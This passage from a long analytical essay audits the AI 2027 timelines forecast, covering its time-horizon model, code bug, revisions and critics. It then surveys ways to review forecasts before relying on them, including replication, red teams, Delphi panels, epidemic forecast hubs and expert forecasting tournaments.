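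The bug also affected how well the model matched METR's past measurements. With the bug, the accelerating curve fitted them badly and the "exponential" curve fitted them fairly well. titotal objected to the label "exponential" because AI's help with research makes even this curve accelerate. After the fix, the accelerating curve fits well and the exponential one does worse on the earliest systems. The forecasters write in the *Response* that the good fit is "in significant part due to luck", since they hadn't tested it before publication, and that they would have found the bug if they had.

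The forecasters don't want to rely too heavily on backcasts, because METR's trend joins three sets of tasks and the oldest results come from very short ones. That is a good reason not to reject a model over a few early data points. But the *m* of 0.6 contradicted the forecasters' own estimate, which could be noticed without METR's data.

### Looking for evidence behind the numbers

The starting horizon is the only measurement in the first table. The required horizon is mostly a guess about how METR's tasks relate to real work, and Lifland's and Jurkovic's estimates of it differ about 80-fold. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need to complete real tasks that take six months. He raised this to 10 years for METR's tasks because they are tidier than real work, and because the people METR timed were less expert and less familiar with the code than a company's own engineers. This 20-fold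 adjustment adds 4.3 doublings, or 19 months if every doubling takes 4.5 months.

A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog argued that AI that could reliably do tasks longer than 10 years would already be superhuman, because an engineer who spends a quarter of a 40-year career writing software does only 10 years of it in a lifetime. This limit is sensible if the tasks resemble real work, but Lifland thinks they may not, so his range extends to 1,200 years.

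To estimate the gap for working without automatic feedback, Lifland guessed that removing such feedback from RE-Bench would add 1 to 18 months. He multiplied that by 2 to 10, since many real tasks are still harder to evaluate, and then by 10 to 50 per cent, since AI would have learned much of this skill while crossing earlier gaps. OpenAI's o3-mini model combined the ranges into 0.8 to 45 months, which he kept because it seemed about right. Readers can dispute each step, as FutureSearch did, but they have no data to check the result against. The reasoning behind the gap for cost and speed contained an outright mistake. In December 2025 Lifland added a note that a better calculation would have given about 8 or 23 months, depending on the data, instead of the 6.9 months he had used.

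The forecasters also gave several arguments that horizon growth would accelerate. One was that companies had begun releasing systems sooner after training them. titotal pointed out that this would make recent progress look faster than it was, and the forecasters withdrew the argument. They also agreed that the recent speed-up in METR's results was not strong evidence of acceleration.

They now rely on two other arguments, and say they should have given acceleration more than a 45 per cent chance. The first is that AI that was better than people at coding tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, and to reach that point the horizon must at some stage grow faster than exponentially. The second is that long tasks depend heavily on planning and correcting mistakes, and these skills carry over between tasks better than specialised knowledge does.

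The argument from infinite horizons is convincing if AI with an infinite horizon is possible, but it doesn't show when the acceleration begins. The *Response* accepts that growth could stay close to exponential until shortly before the end. In the original forecast, any acceleration began immediately, at a horizon of 15 minutes.

Lifland later tested the 10 per cent figure against his own intuition by estimating how hard different increases in the horizon would be. His comparison of growth from one to four hours with growth from one to four weeks implied that each doubling gets about 7 per cent easier. His comparison of one to four weeks with one to four years implied about 30 per cent. By his own judgement, 10 per cent is too high for short tasks and too low for long ones. He made the estimates without knowing what they implied for the model, which was good practice, but they are still one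 person's intuitions.

### Why the starting horizon hardly matters

The 10 per cent figure has a surprising effect on the forecast. Suppose the first doubling takes time *T*. The next takes 0.9*T*, the one after that 0.81*T*, and so on, so *n* doublings take

*T* × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 10*T* × (1 − 0.9ⁿ).

As *n* increases, 0.9ⁿ shrinks toward zero, so even infinitely many doublings take only 10*T*. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite 45 months after March 2025, in December 2028. That date would be the same even if a superhuman coder needed a horizon of a trillion years.

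The starting horizon has little effect for the same reason. The table shows how long it takes to reach Lifland's 10-year horizon, before any adjustment for cost or for AI's help with research.

| Starting horizon | Doublings needed | Wait if every doubling takes 4.5 months | Wait if each takes 10% less time than the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 14.3 | 64 months | 35 months |
| 15 minutes | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |
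| 1 second | 26.1 | 117 months | 42 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 52.1 | 234 months | 45 months |

Starting from a horizon 60 billion times shorter delays the milestone by 8 months on the accelerating curve and by more than 13 years on the constant one. The full simulation is more sensitive to the starting horizon than the accelerating curve alone, because fewer than half of its runs use that curve. When a Reddit user entered a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds, the median moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still the middle of 2026. Johnson argued that the accelerating runs largely determine the early half of the forecast. Lifland at first defended the model's behaviour, then agreed that it was unreasonable for very short horizons.

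The forecasters reply that anyone who changes the starting horizon should also change the first doubling time. They think doublings get easier as AI becomes more capable, so a less capable starting system should have a longer first doubling time. If the doubling time is 4.5 months at a horizon of 15 minutes, it would be almost 13 months at one second, and the wait from there would be 118 months instead of 42. This deals with the nanosecond example, but users of the original program had to make the adjustment themselves.

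The forecast doesn't explain why each doubling should take 10 per cent less time than the last. With a 5 per cent reduction, the wait from a 15-minute time horizon to the target would be 51 months, and the horizon would become infinite after 90. With 15 per cent, those figures would be 28 and 30 months. The simulation drew the first doubling time from a range but used exactly 10 per cent in every accelerating run, so its spread of dates left out one of the largest sources of uncertainty. Lifland added a range for the reduction in his first revision.

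### Drawing other curves through the same data

titotal fitted two accelerating curves, each with three free parameters, to METR's 11 measurements. One used the forecast's equation, with each doubling taking about 8 per cent less time than the last. The other sped up more gradually. They matched the past about equally well, but by 2030 one gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. titotal then drew six possible futures, each of which someone could defend by giving more weight to some measurements than to others.

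| Assumption about growth | Reaches Jurkovic's required horizon | Reaches Lifland's required horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time than the last | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| The forecast's accelerating curve, including AI's help with research | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| The faster rate of 2024–2025 continues | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Growth speeds up gradually | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
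| METR's long-run rate continues | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth levels off at 10 hours | Never | Never |

titotal endorsed none of these curves, and the mid-2026 dates have since passed without a superhuman coder. The forecasters liked this part of the critique and wrote that it would have been at home on their own blog. They were willing to put probabilities on the different curves, whereas titotal thought that plans depending on such forecasts were doomed. The table supports titotal's complaint that the data don't single out the forecast's curve. It doesn't show that a superhuman coder by 2027 was implausible, and two of the six curves would have had one even earlier.

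### What the corrections did to the dates

Lifland revised both methods in May 2025, mostly in response to Johnson, and the changes appeared on the website in June. The time-horizon median moved from August 2027 to February 2029, and the benchmarks-and-gaps median from December 2028 to March 2030. The largest change was a better treatment of diminishing returns to research, which added 13 months to the time-horizon forecast and 8 to the other. Lifland also allowed acceleration to begin later, at longer horizons, which added 5 months to the time-horizon forecast. titotal found this odd because he saw no evidence in the data for a delayed start. Lifland justified it by saying that the arguments for acceleration are stronger for long tasks.

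Fixing the bug in AI's contribution to research as well moved the time-horizon median to November 2029. Together, the corrections almost doubled the median time from publication to a superhuman coder, from 28 months to 55. The chance of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 to about 30 per cent. The forecasters call such changes normal in a young field and stress that 2027 was still plausible. Their response reasonably defends the scenario but does little to justify the original median.

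Most of the large corrections moved the date later, as one would expect if the authors had checked early dates less carefully than late ones. But the corrections are few, and sceptics prompted them, who may have looked harder for errors that made the date too early. Lifland said he had tried not to tune the parameters to fit his existing beliefs, but that he had probably done so to some extent.

### Whether a weak model is better than none

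Lifland and Kokotajlo defended the forecast as the "least bad" model of AI timelines available and challenged others to do better. *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* gives the example of someone deciding whether to go to law school. That person assumes AGI is far off if they ignore it, or that it may be close if they avoid long commitments because the future is uncertain. Since people can't avoid such assumptions, Lifland prefers to start from an explicit model and correct it by judgement. Publishing the model also lets other people find its mistakes, as titotal and Johnson did.

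A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that a bad formal model can be worse than none. His examples were the economist Paul Samuelson's predictions that the Soviet economy would overtake the American one, and *Growth in a Time of Debt*, an economics paper that people used to justify austerity in Europe. A spreadsheet error in the paper left 5 of 20 countries out of an average. Figures like these can do harm when people trust them more than they would the same economists' opinions.

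The AI 2027 forecast carried a similar risk because it had no prominent warning until December 2025 about how much it relied on intuition. Even the best published model may deserve very little weight if all of them are poor.

titotal advised people to make plans that would hold up under extreme uncertainty. The forecasters agreed in principle but found the advice hard to apply without probabilities. Someone who thinks AGI is equally likely in each of the next 1,000 years gives it a 1 per cent chance within a decade. Someone who takes AI researchers' own expectations seriously might give it many times that. Both could call themselves extremely uncertain, yet they would plan very differently.

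It is also unclear how much the forecasters' beliefs depended on the model. One contributor to AI 2027 thought the curve-fitting had not much influenced the beliefs of almost anyone involved, and saw it as a check that the scenario wasn't absurd. Kokotajlo thought this understated the role of the modelling. He had set the scenario in 2027 because that was his median at the time, based partly on a crude early version of the benchmarks-and-gaps model. The later model helped move his median to 2028, but by then rewriting the story would have taken too long.

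Kokotajlo says the model did influence his beliefs, which is a point in its favour. But the forecasters developed the model and the scenario together, so the agreement between the two is weak evidence for either. For readers who already trust Kokotajlo's judgement, a similar date from a model his team built is only a slight reason for more confidence.

### The rebuilt model

On 31 December 2025 the group released a replacement, the AI Futures Model, on a website where visitors can change the parameters. Its main milestone is the Automated Coder, which is somewhat easier to reach than a superhuman coder. It is reached when an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The new model kept the accelerating curve, but the median reduction in doubling time was 8 per cent per doubling instead of 10.

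The forecasters have continued to publish their changes. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved their dates earlier. It added METR's newest results and shortened the estimated current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. Kokotajlo also cut the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

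Of Kokotajlo's two changes, the shorter doubling time has the larger effect. A horizon of three working years is 12.6 doublings from a horizon of one hour. If the doubling time is constant, cutting it from 5.5 months to 4 shortens the time needed by 19 months, and lowering the requirement to one year shortens it by another 6.

Lowering the required horizon was defensible, because if a system is unusually useful for its measured horizon, a shorter horizon may be enough. But nobody measured that usefulness on a fixed scale. Opus 4.6 also made the forecast date earlier in three ways, as a new data point, as a reason for a faster trend and as a reason for a lower requirement. An auditor should check whether one piece of evidence is being counted more than once.

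By August the group had a new preferred method. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, acknowledge that it is unclear what time horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would do. They also say that disagreements over how strongly the trend accelerates can lead to vastly different forecasts. They now prefer to use coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers. In the simplest version, the part of the uplift above 1 doubles every *D* months, so the wait is

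*D* × log₂((*U* − 1)/(*u* − 1)),

where *u* is the uplift today and *U* is the uplift at the milestone. Kokotajlo's medians are a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a required uplift of 20. They give a wait of 21 months, until May 2028. The table changes one input at a time.

| Inputs | Wait |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 21 months |
| Required uplift of 32 | 25 months |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 15 months |
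| Current uplift of 1.2 | 33 months |
| Current uplift of 4 | 13 months |

The required uplift matters much less than the required horizon did. The weak point is now the current uplift, for which the evidence is poor. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, but METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. In an internal survey at Anthropic, employees' average estimate was 4. Anthropic's surveys imply that the part of the uplift above 1 doubled every two months, or every three and a half months after Lifland and colleagues corrected for an unusually strong new model. Kokotajlo chose a doubling time of five months, partly because two researchers he respects thought growth was slower. Future studies can at least measure the uplift directly, whereas nobody can yet observe the horizon that full automation will require.

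The forecasters also tried a method based on AI companies' revenue. All three methods gave similar dates, which surprised the forecasters and made them somewhat more confident. This agreement deserves little weight, because the same people set the inputs for all three and had published the time-horizon result months earlier. The agreement would be stronger evidence if someone who didn't know that result had set the inputs for uplift and revenue.

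The two main forecasters' overall medians have moved as follows.

| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2028 | 2030 |
| Just before the April 2026 update | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The latest dates are close to the original ones, but this doesn't show that the original model was right, because the milestone is easier, the equations are different, and AI progress in early 2026 was faster than the forecasters had expected. The August forecasts also assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, and their ranges are still wide. Lifland's 80 per cent range runs from June 2027 to October 2070.

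### An audit checklist

The following steps apply to any quantitative forecast that comes with its code. Without the code, an auditor can still do steps 1, 3 and 4, and often step 6 by hand.

1. Write the milestone as a test that someone could carry out, and list the events that the forecast assumes away. Check that the model, the story and the headline all use this milestone.
2. Run the code and reproduce the main result. Find the script and settings behind every published graph, and treat any graph without them as an illustration.
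3. Label each input as a measurement, an estimate from data or a judgement. Where an author has adjusted a measurement, record the original value and the adjustment separately.
4. Ask which inputs rest on the same evidence, and whether that evidence moves the date the same way each time.
5. Enter absurd values, one input at a time. Look for inputs that should matter but don't, and for guesses that change the date by years.
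6. Work out what the main equation does in the long run. If it reaches infinity or a ceiling, calculate when, and find out which inputs set that date.
7. Run the model backwards and compare the results with past data and with the authors' own estimates of the past.
8. Fit at least two other curves with no more free parameters, and put their dates next to the original forecast.
9. Give the structure to someone who hasn't seen the result and ask them to choose the inputs. The gap between their date and the authors' date is a rough measure of how much depends on judgement.
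10. List every correction since publication, with its size and direction. If most of them move the date the same way, look for more errors of that kind.
11. Ask the authors what date they expected before they built the model, and what result would have changed their minds.

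## Outside review and expert agreement before others rely on a model

Volunteers found the faults in the AI 2027 timelines forecast, and they started after the scenario was already in circulation. This is normal in AI forecasting, where Sarma and colleagues found that nobody systematically replicates the influential models. In a report that language models largely drafted, they recommend the kind of scrutiny that climate models and economic projections get, with reviewers who are independent of the companies whose future they are judging. They list four kinds of review: independent replication, rival models, red teams and a shared record of assumptions.

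### Replication, rival models and red teams

The quickest replication is to run the authors' code and see whether it produces the published dates. Rebuilding the model from its written description takes longer but catches more, because any difference between the two versions points to a bug or to an assumption missing from the description. Someone who had rebuilt the AI 2027 model this way would probably have noticed that the simulation didn't use the curve in the write-up. But replication can't show that a model's design is right, because a faithful copy of a badly designed model gives the same bad dates.

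Outside review can catch errors that peer review misses. In 2026 Aygün and colleagues reported in *Nature* that software written by their AI system had predicted American COVID-19 hospital admissions with 11 per cent less error than the combined forecast of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). They had tested the software on the 2024–25 season after that season ended, using the final figures, whereas the CDC's forecasters had worked from preliminary figures, some of which later changed a great deal. Bracher and Funk (2026), in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, obtained the data and sorted the forecasts by the size of these changes. Where the latest figure available to the CDC's forecasters later changed by 1 per cent or less, the software and the combined forecast were equally accurate. Where it changed by more than a quarter, the software's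 error was 31 per cent lower. Nearly all of the software's advantage came from information that was not available when the CDC's forecasts were made.

A revised version of the system later submitted forecasts in real time and came first for all three diseases it covered. The fault was therefore in the test, and the general approach may be sound. Backtests of AI forecasts carry the same risk. METR has re-estimated the time horizons of older systems with new tasks, so a model tested on 2024 with those estimates would use information from 2026.

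Comparing rival models tests the design itself. If a model based on time horizons and one based on economic output give dates 15 years apart, at least one has the wrong structure or inputs. Agreement is harder to interpret, because two models can look different and still share a doubling time or an author. Sarma and colleagues suggest bringing in econometricians, cognitive scientists and historians of technology, who would be less likely to start from the same assumptions.

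A red team is a group whose job is to find ways the forecast could be wrong. The idea comes from intelligence analysis. For a simple model, the team can start with arithmetic. Suppose a forecast puts a milestone 32 months away because it needs eight doublings of four months each. The red team asks what would push the wait past five years. Each doubling would have to take more than seven and a half months, and METR's long-run average is about seven. A return to roughly that average would therefore add two years or more, even without a war, regulation or a technical barrier.

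The team should also look for ways the milestone could come early. A team told to find only reasons for delay will correct the errors that make the date too early and leave those that make it too late, as may have happened with AI 2027. A red team shows how a forecast could fail, but this gives little evidence of how likely the failure is.

### A shared table of assumptions

Sarma and colleagues' fourth proposal is a public record of the assumptions behind each leading model. A small version for three models covered earlier might look like this.

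| | Biological anchors (2020) | Davidson's takeoff model (2023) | AI 2027 timelines forecast (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milestone | AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did | AI that can do all cognitive tasks | AI that outdoes the best engineers at coding |
| Algorithmic progress | Efficiency doubles every 32 months | As slow as in biological anchors | Half of all AI progress at the 2024 rate |
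| AI speeds up AI research | No | Yes | Yes |
| Most influential guess | Computing power needed | The same, taken from biological anchors, and the gap between partial and full automation | Time horizon or skill gaps to be crossed |

The rows show that the models forecast different things, and that the first two share a growth rate and their most influential guess. But the table can't show that a shared entry is wrong, as the one for algorithmic progress was.

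### Asking several experts for one number

Some entries in such a table have no measurement behind them. For these, a modeller can at least replace one person's guess with several people's. Researchers at RAND developed the Delphi method for this purpose in the 1950s. It keeps the experts apart, because in a meeting the most senior or most confident person tends to sway the others. A Delphi study of the time horizon needed for a superhuman coder would go roughly as follows:

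1. A coordinator who has no stake in the answer recruits experts known to disagree, and defines the milestone so that everyone is estimating the same thing.
2. Each expert answers alone, giving a low, a middle and a high estimate with reasons.
3. The coordinator sends everyone the full set of answers and reasons without names, and asks those with extreme answers to explain them.
4. Each expert revises the estimate or says why it should stand.
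5. The coordinator repeats steps 3 and 4 until the answers stop moving, usually after two to four rounds, and publishes the first and last sets of answers along with the reasons.

The modeller should then run the model once for each expert, because averaging their inputs can produce a date that nobody believes. Lifland's median for this input was 10 years and Jurkovic's was a month and a half. With a starting horizon of 15 minutes and a constant doubling time of 4.5 months, Lifland's value takes 73 months to reach and Jurkovic's takes 45. Averaging the two medians on a logarithmic scale gives 59 months, which doesn't show that the separate results are more than two years apart.

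Delphi rounds can reveal a misread question, a forgotten fact or a good argument from someone with an unusual view, but they can't correct a mistaken belief that all the experts share. Answers may also be closer together in the last round only because people got tired of defending theirs, so the first-round answers should be published too.

### How epidemic forecasters organised it

During the COVID-19 pandemic, epidemiologists combined several of these steps in a routine that AI forecasters could copy. In *The Variations of SIkJalpha Model for COVID-19 Forecasting and Scenario Projections*, Srivastava (2022) describes taking part in five collaborations called hubs. Every week, forecast hubs collect predictions for up to four weeks ahead. Every month or two, scenario hubs collect projections for months or years ahead. The organisers of a scenario hub first specify the scenarios, then each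 team models them independently, and the hub combines the results into an ensemble.

One such assumption was how quickly immunity fades. The scenario hub specified how long protection lasts and how much of it remains against infection, hospital admission and death, while each team used its own equations for how the virus spreads. Different beliefs about immunity therefore could not explain disagreements between teams. Srivastava also ran the same code for every region and submitted results to the forecast hub without adjusting them by hand. Faulty data sometimes produced odd forecasts, but this approach also prevented Srivastava from changing results because they looked wrong.

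Cramer and colleagues (2022, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*) compared 27 models from the American forecast hub that had regularly predicted weekly deaths. About two-thirds were more accurate than a naive baseline, and individual models did well in some periods and places and badly in others. The ensemble was the most consistently accurate. Errors were three to five times as large at 20 weeks ahead as at one week.

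An AI hub could work in a similar way. Its organisers might tell every team to assume that spending on computing power grows at a stated rate until 2030 and that no government restricts development. Each team would then report its probability of the milestone for every year, along with predictions of test results due in the next few months, which could be scored. But the organisers would have far less data to learn from, because an AI milestone happens only once, while deaths are reported every week in every state. Projections for a scenario are also hard to score because the world never follows the scenario exactly. And if the organisers choose a bad assumption, it affects every team's projections.

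### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Hubs average over disagreements without resolving them. Another approach is to have people argue until the better case wins, and forecasting tournaments on world politics gave some reason to expect this to work. *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) reports that, in a tournament run by the American intelligence agencies' research arm, the winning team's best method of combining forecasts beat the average of untrained people working alone by 60 per cent. Researchers dispute how much of this gain came from teamwork. According to a reanalysis that Mellers describes in *Adversarial Collaboration on the Forecaster Benefits of Teams and Training*, some forecasters may have looked better than they were because they could choose easier questions.

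Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting tournaments suit existential risk badly because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good short-term proxies for distant outcomes are hard to find. The Forecasting Research Institute tried to address these problems with the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022.

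The 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on nuclear weapons, disease, AI and other risks. They answered questions about the next few years, 2030, 2050 and 2100. They first forecast alone, then worked in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, then in mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments. According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023), the institute paid participants on long-range questions for accurately predicting other participants' forecasts, because nobody can yet score a forecast for 2100. It also gave prizes for good written explanations.

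The medians at the end were still far apart.

| Question | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction by 2100 | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 (at least a tenth of humanity dies within five years) | 9% | 20% |
| The philosopher Nick Bostrom says by 2030 that AGI exists | 1% | 9% |
| Median date for advanced AI, defined by four tests | 2060 | 2046 |

The institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* says that few people changed their minds, even among the most active, and that the two groups were furthest apart on AI. However, the spread of the superforecasters' dates for advanced AI shrank by 38 per cent during the tournament, while the AI experts' spread grew by 35 per cent. On the Bostrom question the experts' spread tripled, but only five of them answered it, so one or two people could have caused the change.

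Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, think participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely when they were unlikely to be proved wrong. As support, they note that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run. These participants also overestimated how worried the others were.

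Participants who commented on the announcement gave more ordinary reasons. By the time the two groups met, they had been working for months and were losing energy. They argued in comment threads, often waited more than a week for a reply, and barely knew their dozen teammates, most of whom were anonymous. One had wanted to set up calls to discuss the disagreements. Another commenter noted that 51 per cent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 per cent of the superforecasters. The experts who took part weren't typical, since about 42 per cent had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common. The tournament is therefore good evidence that months of written argument don't produce agreement on AI, but weaker evidence about what a few days of conversation would do.

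The long-range answers were also less reliable than they look. In a survey after the tournament, the superforecasters' median estimate was a 3.8 per cent chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15 per cent in a single year by 2070, but a 3 per cent chance that it would do so by 2100. Anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100, so the second figure can't be lower unless some of the forecasters contradicted themselves. Someone using expert estimates in a model should ask for the same quantity in two ways and check that the answers are consistent.

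The institute also ran Cotra's biological anchors model with the superforecasters' medians for some inputs, keeping her estimates of the computing power required. The model's median date became about 2080, while Cotra herself favoured 2040 by then. Her original growth rates have turned out to be too slow, so the superforecasters' inputs moved the model further from what happened. Outside estimates make a model less dependent on one author, but they can be less accurate than the author's own.

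### How the short-range forecasts turned out

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, from the same institute, gives the probability each group had assigned to the AI results that occurred.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
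| Score on MMLU (knowledge of 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. That result alone doesn't show that experts should set the inputs to AI models, because on the climate questions both groups expected too much progress and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed about 10,000 tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 320,000 and the experts 600,000. Perhaps the experts expected faster progress in their own fields, which helped them on AI and hurt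 them on climate technology. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

Individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend, partly because many questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule and no evidence that it beat the trend rule. A modeller who consults experts about a short-range input should therefore compare their answer with a trend extrapolation before using it.

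The institute had also hoped to learn whose long-range views to trust, but it found almost no correlation between accuracy on the 38 questions and beliefs about existential risk. During the tournament, the people most and least worried about AI had already agreed to a surprising degree on 45 shorter-range indicators. If two people make the same forecasts for the next three years but disagree about the rest of the century, scoring those three years can't show whose long-range view is more accurate.

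### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The institute's next project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), began in June 2025 and surveys the same people every few months. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports answers to the second survey from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The experts included 60 economists and 97 think-tank researchers as well as computer scientists and people from industry, so the panel is broader than the tournament was. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in the forecasts to disagreement between experts, which a single median would not show.

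The experts gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. Events can settle a question like this long before its deadline, and experts may change their minds well before that. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes how the panel repeated one of its original questions for the first time in June 2026, so readers can track how the same group's views change.

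One question in the first survey caused a dispute. Respondents read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030 and estimated what percentage of the panel would then choose each as the best match. The institute reported the results as probabilities, writing that the average expert saw a 23 per cent chance of rapid progress.

Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that a share of votes isn't a probability. A candidate whom a pollster expects to get 55 per cent of the vote may have a 90 per cent chance of winning. The same confusion can distort an AI forecast. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 20 per cent chance. If it happens, the expert expects 90 per cent of the panel to recognise it, and if it doesn't, 15 per cent will still call progress rapid. The expected share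 is

0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 15% = 30%.

The expert answers 30, and a reader who takes this for a probability overstates the expert's belief by half. The institute asked about votes because it can score those predictions and pay people for accuracy. In December 2025 it corrected the wording of *Introducing LEAP*, which now says that the average expert thinks 23 per cent of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. But if some experts also mistook the question for one about probability, no correction can recover what they meant.

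Bouchard also objected that even the slow scenario assumed a lot of progress. In it, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots load dishwashers in some homes. Someone who expected AI to stall had no matching option, and calling so much progress "slow" may have pushed everyone's answers upward. Connacher Murphy, one of the report's authors, replied that "best match" covers slower outcomes too, that other questions allowed for a wider range, and that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already happened.

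The programming part now looks unambitious, because METR found that by February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 had about an even chance of completing 12-hour tasks. But the objection about the options doesn't depend on who was right about progress, and finding out how much the wording mattered would require asking the question in different ways. In an earlier survey by the institute, members of the public put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 5 per cent when asked for a percentage, but at 1 in 15 million when asked for odds and shown examples such as being struck by lightning. Experts and superforecasters are probably less easily swayed by wording, but the tournament didn't test this.

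### Acting without a consensus

If months of paid argument barely changed anyone's mind, a decision-maker who waits for experts to agree may still be waiting when the outcome is known. Sarma and colleagues write, "Waiting for consensus is not a strategy." They also suggest that forecasters may lack shared standards for what counts as evidence, in which case more data alone won't end the disagreement.

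Agreement isn't always a good sign. The superforecasters' views on advanced AI grew closer together, yet they underestimated the AI benchmarks more than any other group. A widely accepted forecast can also change what happens. Moore's law began as an observation about the number of components on a chip, and the industry turned it into a schedule. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because companies knew they would fall behind if they missed it. The accuracy of such a forecast is weaker evidence of the forecaster's understanding than it seems.

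New developments can also make a review out of date. The International AI Safety Report of January 2025 needed two updates that year. Sarma and colleagues' report has a similar problem. One chapter lists a Google model's score on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, as about 85 per cent, but a table in the next chapter still lists leading models as well below expert level on the test.

They recommend finding out whether experts disagree about facts, theories or values, rather than seeking consensus. Suppose one adviser expects automated research in 2028 because time horizons are doubling every four months. Another expects it in 2035 because success on benchmarks carries over poorly to real work. A third accepts either date but would tolerate more risk in return for faster medical progress. METR's next results bear on the first adviser's claim, and studies inside companies could test the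 second's. The third adviser's position is a value judgement, which no forecast can settle. A minister given only a median of the three would not learn why the advisers disagree or which of their claims can be tested.

There is also a case for patience. Sarma and colleagues note that premature regulation can favour large companies over small ones and discourage research without anyone ever knowing what was lost. These harms are spread out and hard to measure, so people who vividly imagine a catastrophe tend to overlook them.

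### Matching the review to the use

The amount of review should therefore depend on how the forecast will be used. Sarma and colleagues supply several parts of a rule for deciding this. They would use forecasts to choose which scenarios to prepare for, rather than to plan around a single date. They separate investments that make sense whether transformative AI comes in 2030 or 2050, such as the expertise to test AI systems, from measures that make sense only if it comes soon. They also want security measures to respond to demonstrated AI abilities, and labour policy to respond to observed effects on jobs. The three grades below, and the review attached to each, combine their advice with the evidence from audits, hubs and tournaments.

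| Use | Review needed first | What the forecast can support |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting discussion | A milestone that someone could check, published assumptions and a plain statement of which inputs are guesses | Questions worth asking |
| Contingency planning | All of the above, a replication by someone outside the team, and at least one rival model or independent set of inputs | A range of scenarios to prepare for and signs to watch |
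| Costly or irreversible policy | All of the above, a red team that looks for errors in both directions, several experts' estimates of the most influential guesses, and a record of scored short-range forecasts | The timing of a policy that remains worthwhile across the dates that survive review |

For the last grade, a calculation can show whether the remaining disagreement matters. Suppose a measure costs $1 billion and would prevent $10 billion of damage if the milestone comes by 2030, and nothing otherwise. The measure is worth taking if the chance of the milestone coming by then exceeds 10 per cent. If the rival models give chances between 20 and 60 per cent, the government can act without knowing which model is right. If they give chances between 3 and 30 per cent, the decision depends on which model the government uses, and further review is worth paying for.

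Few AI forecasts, if any, would now meet the standard for the third grade. Some policies can go ahead anyway because they don't need a forecast. If a model can already help someone make a dangerous pathogen, its developer can decide whether to restrict it without knowing when AGI will arrive. When a decision does depend on that date and can't wait for the review, a government can choose a reversible version, such as a rule that expires after two years unless legislators renew it. This suggestion is also part of the synthesis.

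Sarma and colleagues propose explicit triggers for reconsidering a plan, such as AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own, or automating more than half of AI research. They don't want these triggers to put a policy into effect automatically, because AI has already passed many thresholds that once seemed remarkable, and people disputed what each one meant. METR's November results, at about a working week, are already close to the first trigger, so a planner who adopts it should schedule the reassessment now.

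## Comparing forecasts with events and deciding how to weigh them

Forecasters' dates for AGI are nearly all still in the future, but many of their predictions about benchmarks, company revenues and the speed of research have come due since 2021. Comparing these predictions with what happened helps a reader decide how much weight to give a forecast, as long as the reader also checks who graded the predictions and how.

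### How fast the world has moved compared with AI 2027

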